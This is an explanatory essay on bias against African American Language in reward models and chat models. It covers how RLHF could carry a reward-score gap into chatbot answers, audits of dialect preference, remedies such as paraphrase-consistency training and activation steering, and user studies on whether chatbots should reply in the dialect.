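The percentages can be misleading because Pan and colleagues calculated them only for questions that a model had answered correctly in WME, and accuracy on those questions can only stay the same or fall. On one test set, Gemma-2B's accuracy on the questions altered for AAL was 0.1 points higher than in WME, but it fell by 15.6 points on those it had answered correctly in WME. Most of that loss must reflect answers changing in both directions, which a noise control would probably produce too.

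### What would settle the question?

A decisive test would compare AAL completions with equally altered WME completions to the same prompt. The original WME score then drops out:

(WME score − AAL score) − (WME score − control score) = control score − AAL score

If AAL scores lower than the control, something about the dialect is causing the extra penalty. The control should match the AAL text in length, number of changed words and perplexity. A second control in informal WME would help distinguish a penalty for AAL from a penalty for casual writing.

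The AAL text should come from AAL speakers. Some answers should be written first in AAL and others first in WME, so that translation errors affect both dialects. AAL speakers should also judge which answer is better in each version. Otherwise, a model could lose accuracy because translation changed the quality of the answers and the original label no longer fits.

The test would not need a huge number of items. Suppose a model ranks 10% of the items correctly in only one of the two altered versions. With 1,843 items, the standard error of the accuracy difference would be about √(0.10/1843), or 0.7 percentage points, so an extra loss of two points on AAL would be fairly easy to detect.

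As a first step, researchers could score the RewardBench texts after the grammar stage and again after the spelling stage to see how much of the penalty comes from the respelled words. If the models still clearly favoured WME after the grammar changes alone, spellings such as "lans" and "tops" could not be the whole explanation. This test needs no new data, and Mire and colleagues estimate that reproducing all their results takes fewer than 50 hours of GPU time.

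## Does the bias reach chatbots, and what could be done?

Mire and colleagues did not train a chatbot, so their results don't show whether the bias would change what a chatbot writes. The mathematics of RLHF shows how a gap in reward scores could do so. The size of the change depends heavily on how often the chatbot wrote in AAL before RLHF.

### From a score gap to a chatbot's answers

RLHF rewards high scores, but it also penalises a chatbot for moving away from the model it started as. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, write the combined reward as:

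R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π is the chatbot in training, and the other symbols have the same meaning as for DPO. To find the chatbot with the highest average R, define a candidate:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r and substituting the result into R gives:

average R = β log Z(x) − β × average of log[π(y|x) / π*(y|x)]

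The first term is the same for every chatbot. The average in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. The candidate is therefore the ideal result of training.

Suppose every WME answer has an AAL counterpart with the same content and a score lower by Δ. Dividing the two probabilities cancels Z(x):

new odds of WME = old odds of WME × exp(Δ/β)

If Δ/β is 1, the odds of a WME answer rise by a factor of about 2.7. A chatbot that started at even odds would answer in WME 73% of the time. One that already answered in WME 99% of the time would rise only to 99.6%, so its AAL answers would fall from one in 100 to about one in 270, a large relative drop that few users would notice.

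The gap matters more where AAL answers are already common, such as when a user asks for AAL or wants help finishing a post written in it. Mire and colleagues did not test prompts that explicitly request a dialect.

Their effect sizes also don't determine Δ/β, because d does not depend on β, which developers choose. A gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 2.7 if β is 0.5, but by 148 if β is 0.1.

Real training also falls short of the ideal, because the optimiser learns only from answers the chatbot writes. If 1% of its answers are in AAL and it writes four per prompt, only about 4% of prompts get an AAL answer, and the other 96% have none for the score gap to affect.

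### The nearest training experiment

Barnhart and colleagues trained Meta's open model Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness. In one version, called RLOO, the model wrote several answers to each prompt and a reward model scored them. Training then favoured answers that scored above the average of the others. In the paper's main text, they identify the reward model as Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, one of the 17 in the AAL study, but as ArmoRM in an appendix footnote.

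The researchers then tested for covert stereotypes. They gave the model prompts such as "A person who says … is", with an AAL or a WME tweet in the gap, and compared the probabilities of words such as "lazy" and "brilliant". For tweets with the same meaning, the association score is:

association = average of log[P(trait | AAL tweet) / P(trait | WME tweet)]

A score of 0.35 means the trait is about 1.4 times as likely after the AAL tweet. The scores below also include a comparison of tweets with different meanings. ORPO, like DPO, needs no separate reward model. The last row shows Meta's own chat version.

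| Version of Llama 3 8B | Unfavourable traits | Favourable traits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| RLOO | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| DPO | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| ORPO | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Meta's chat version | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.18 |

Training a language model with the reward model barely changed its associations with AAL speakers. The language model linked them with both very bad and very good traits before and after training.

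Barnhart and colleagues found that DPO more than doubled the gap between unfavourable and favourable traits. The model had rated prestigious jobs about 5% less likely after AAL text, and DPO increased this to about 29%. The researchers describe the changes across all their methods as marginal, but these two are larger than that. The paper gives no margins of error for these averages.

The RLOO result is weak evidence about reward models because the training hardly worked. The chatbot's average score from OffsetBias fell from −6.84 to −7.10, and its ArmoRM score rose only from 0.062 to 0.064. A reward model's bias can't influence a chatbot much if the chatbot hasn't learned to get higher rewards. The experiment also measured stereotypes about speakers, not the dialect of the chatbot's answers. A chatbot could stop writing AAL without changing the stereotypes it expresses about AAL speakers,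 or the reverse.

### Do finished chat models favour WME?

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, an audit published in July 2026, comes closer to measuring what chatbots write. The researchers took 17,479 tweets in AAL, had Google's Gemini translate them into WME, and split each version into a beginning and a continuation. They tested six open chat models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. After an AAL beginning, all six assigned a higher probability to the WME continuation than to the AAL one.

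The researchers also asked the models to choose which continuation best followed the text. This gave a less uniform result.

| Model | Chose WME after WME text | Chose WME after AAL text |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Medium | 80% | 70% |
| Phi-4 | 79% | 60% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 71% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 49% | 50% |
| Gemma-3 | 66% | 37% |

After AAL text, four of the six models chose WME more often than AAL, DeepSeek was evenly split, and Gemma usually chose AAL. On average, the six models chose WME 68% of the time after WME text and 55% of the time after AAL text. They therefore adapted somewhat to the dialect, whereas the 17 reward models hardly rewarded matching it.

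The multiple-choice result also depends on where the tweets are cut. With a different cutting point, all six models chose the AAL continuation more than half the time after AAL text. The researchers explain that the continuation in the other dialect then often had missing or repeated words where it joined the beginning, so models avoided it for reasons unrelated to dialect.

They instead use a probability score as their main measure, and it favoured WME no matter where they cut the tweets. But this score adds up the preference for WME after both kinds of text, so any bonus for matching the dialect cancels out. The score also doesn't control for noise. One AAL continuation ends "it Would Hang Upp", and unusual spelling and capitals make any text less probable. The audit is good evidence that these models assign AAL tweets lower probability than their WME translations, but weaker evidence that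 the models would answer an AAL speaker in WME because of the dialect.

The audit tested only finished chat models, so it can't connect the preference for WME to reward models either. A model could have picked up the preference from its initial training on internet text, from example answers or from preference training. Running the same test on each model before and after preference training would help separate these causes.

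### Where could the bias come from?

One possible cause is a shortage of AAL in preference data. The models' training data has low AAL scores (0.05 to 0.08), which is consistent with this. These scores don't mean that 5% to 8% of the data is AAL, because the original RewardBench answers, which are in WME, score about the same. The classifier also gives the translated answers low scores, so it could miss some AAL in chatbot-style text.

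The scarcity of AAL in the preference data explains poor accuracy better than it explains a preference for WME. If none of the answers in the preference pairs are in AAL, training never directly teaches the model to score AAL lower, and its scores for AAL depend on what it has learned from other text. For example, it could have learned to penalise spelling mistakes and then treated AAL spellings as mistakes. Where AAL did appear, labellers could also have taught the model the bias directly if they read AAL as rude or careless.

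The bias may also come from the language model on which a reward model is built. Christian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma favoured different values even after training on the same preference data. They studied values, not dialect, but reward models could inherit attitudes to AAL in the same way. Llama 3 8B associated AAL with unfavourable traits before Barnhart and colleagues gave it any preference training. In *The Dialect Tax*, Ai2's two reward models had opposite preferences, which also suggests that the starting model matters.

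These causes can work together. Pretraining could introduce the bias against AAL, and preference data with almost no AAL would do little to correct it. To measure how much each cause contributes, researchers could train reward models from several starting models and, for each one, vary only the amount of AAL in the preference data.

### What could reduce it?

Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores targets the gap most directly. Wu and colleagues, who built reWordBench, added a penalty that grows with the difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase. This roughly halved the accuracy lost to altered text on RewardBench's harder chat items. The method also helped with kinds of alteration that were not used in training. Answers produced with the new reward model won up to 59% of comparisons against those produced with a standard one.

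Wu and colleagues did not test AAL. If developers used AAL versions as the paraphrases, training would push Δ towards zero and exp(Δ/β) towards one. RLHF would no longer reduce a chatbot's use of AAL, but it wouldn't increase it either, so a chatbot that began at 99% WME would stay there. The AAL versions would also have to be good, because training on errors such as "tops" for "types" would teach a reward model not to penalize garbled words.

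Adding AAL to preference data is a more obvious remedy, but the one direct attempt discussed here was disappointing. Barnhart and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to translate 74,806 samples of the Anthropic data into AAL. They trained one model with DPO on the translations alone and another on an equal mixture of translated and original data. Both models linked traits somewhat more strongly with AAL on average, but raising the scores of good and bad traits equally does not remove a difference between them, and the overall pattern of stereotypes remained.

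The design of the data could matter more than the amount. Training on pairs of AAL answers should help a reward model rank AAL answers accurately, but it can't teach the model to score AAL and WME equally, because the loss never compares the two. That requires equally good answers to the same prompt in both dialects, and either a label that marks them as tied or a penalty like the one Wu and colleagues used. The experiment with translated data didn't measure ranking accuracy, so it doesn't show whether AAL pairs would improve it.

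Activation steering changes the finished chatbot instead of its reward model. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* describes two steps. The researchers first ran 7,000 pairs of texts through a model and averaged the difference between its internal activations for AAL and WME. They then added this difference, scaled to a chosen strength, to four of the model's layers while it was working:

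new activation = old activation + strength × layer weight × dialect direction

To choose the layers, they disrupted the AAL features in the model's input and looked for where restoring the original activations moved the model most towards the AAL continuation. The method leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

On 2,000 test pairs, steering raised how often the models chose AAL continuations after AAL text by 18 to 24 points, to between 50% and 66%. Fine-tuning on matching continuations raised that share by only 6 to 12 points. After WME text, the models still chose WME continuations almost as often as before, and their scores on general knowledge and arithmetic tests changed by at most 2.5 points. However, Phi-3's perplexity on WME text rose by 19%.

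Three AAL speakers also compared steered and ordinary continuations for 200 posts without knowing which was which. They judged the steered version the better match for the writer's dialect 73% of the time and the ordinary version 10% of the time. They flagged 5% of the steered continuations and 35% of the ordinary ones as exaggerated. The speakers were members of the research team, so an independent panel would be a useful check.

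The absolute percentages deserve some caution. Without steering, Gemma chose AAL after AAL text 63% of the time in the main audit but 43% on the test pairs. According to the paper, the two sets of results are not directly comparable because they come from different samples, but the 20-point difference is far larger than the test's margin of error of about two points. The comparison between steered and unsteered models is more reliable because both used the same pairs.

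Steering also raised, by 4 to 14 percentage points, the share of tweets that the models gave the same sentiment label (positive, negative or neutral) in both dialects. This consistency is closer to equal service than a preference for AAL continuations is, although two matching labels can both be wrong.

### Should a chatbot answer in AAL?

An AAL speaker can reasonably expect answers as accurate, safe and useful as anyone else's without wanting them in AAL. Equal service and answers in AAL are separate goals that require different tests. Chatbots usually answer in WME, so the most relevant test of equal service is whether a reward model can pick the better of two WME answers to an AAL prompt. Mire and colleagues measured ranking accuracy with both the prompt and the answers in AAL, so the four-point drop they found does not show how well reward models do on that test.

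User studies give little support for having chatbots reply to AAL speakers in AAL by default. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) used three language models to rewrite the chatbot's lines in 100 written dialogues with a low, medium or high amount of AAL. The dialogues were set in areas such as healthcare, education and customer service. Twelve university students who regularly used AAL rated the WME chatbot best on every measure, with an especially large lead for trustworthiness and for suiting its role.

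The ratings generally fell as the amount of AAL increased, but the quality of the AAL was probably part of the reason. The strongest versions averaged more than three respelled pronunciations per turn, and Finch and colleagues think this made them exaggerated and offensive. Raters also commented that most of the chatbots sounded like a young man, although the instructions called for a middle-aged Black woman. The researchers rewrote only the chatbot's lines and left the user's unchanged, so the study tested how people rate answers in AAL, but not how they rate a chatbot that mirrors a user's AAL.

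In speech, however, eight raters preferred a chatbot with a Black speaker's voice and WME wording to one with a standard American voice and the same wording. A chatbot with the Black voice and a little AAL also scored higher than the standard chatbot on warmth, similarity to the rater and willingness to engage. The groups were small and came from one university, but their ratings suggest that a chatbot can feel more familiar without changing its grammar.

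Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans what they wanted from a language model in situations such as email, text messages, customer service and education. The options included always using WME, always using AAL, detecting the user's dialect automatically and letting the user switch. Most people favoured either WME or being able to switch. They preferred WME for email and were more open to automatic detection in text messages.

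In a second part of the study, 228 Black Americans judged continuations of interviews and tweets without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. When models were given suitable instructions and real examples, the judges found their AAL about as authentic as transcribed speech, and generally not mocking or offensive. Poor imitation therefore can't fully explain the reluctance to have AAL in formal settings.

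Writing tools raise a different problem, because they change the user's own words. In *Should AI Mimic People?*, a study by Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), Black users mostly found such tools helpful. But a majority said the suggestions were not designed for them, especially because the tools marked common AAL words as errors. They worried that this could erode their language and culture, but they also questioned the authenticity of software that tried to sound like them. A tool can avoid the first problem by leaving correct AAL unchanged, without writing any itself.

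Mire and colleagues argue that AAL speakers should have the power to decide how these systems use their dialect. Speakers want different things, and developers who set one policy for everyone would ignore those differences. Even if the technology improved, companies could still exploit AAL without understanding its cultural importance, and models that handle AAL better could make surveillance of Black communities easier. Mire and colleagues therefore want AAL speakers involved in design from the start, including in decisions about whether a chatbot should produce AAL at all.
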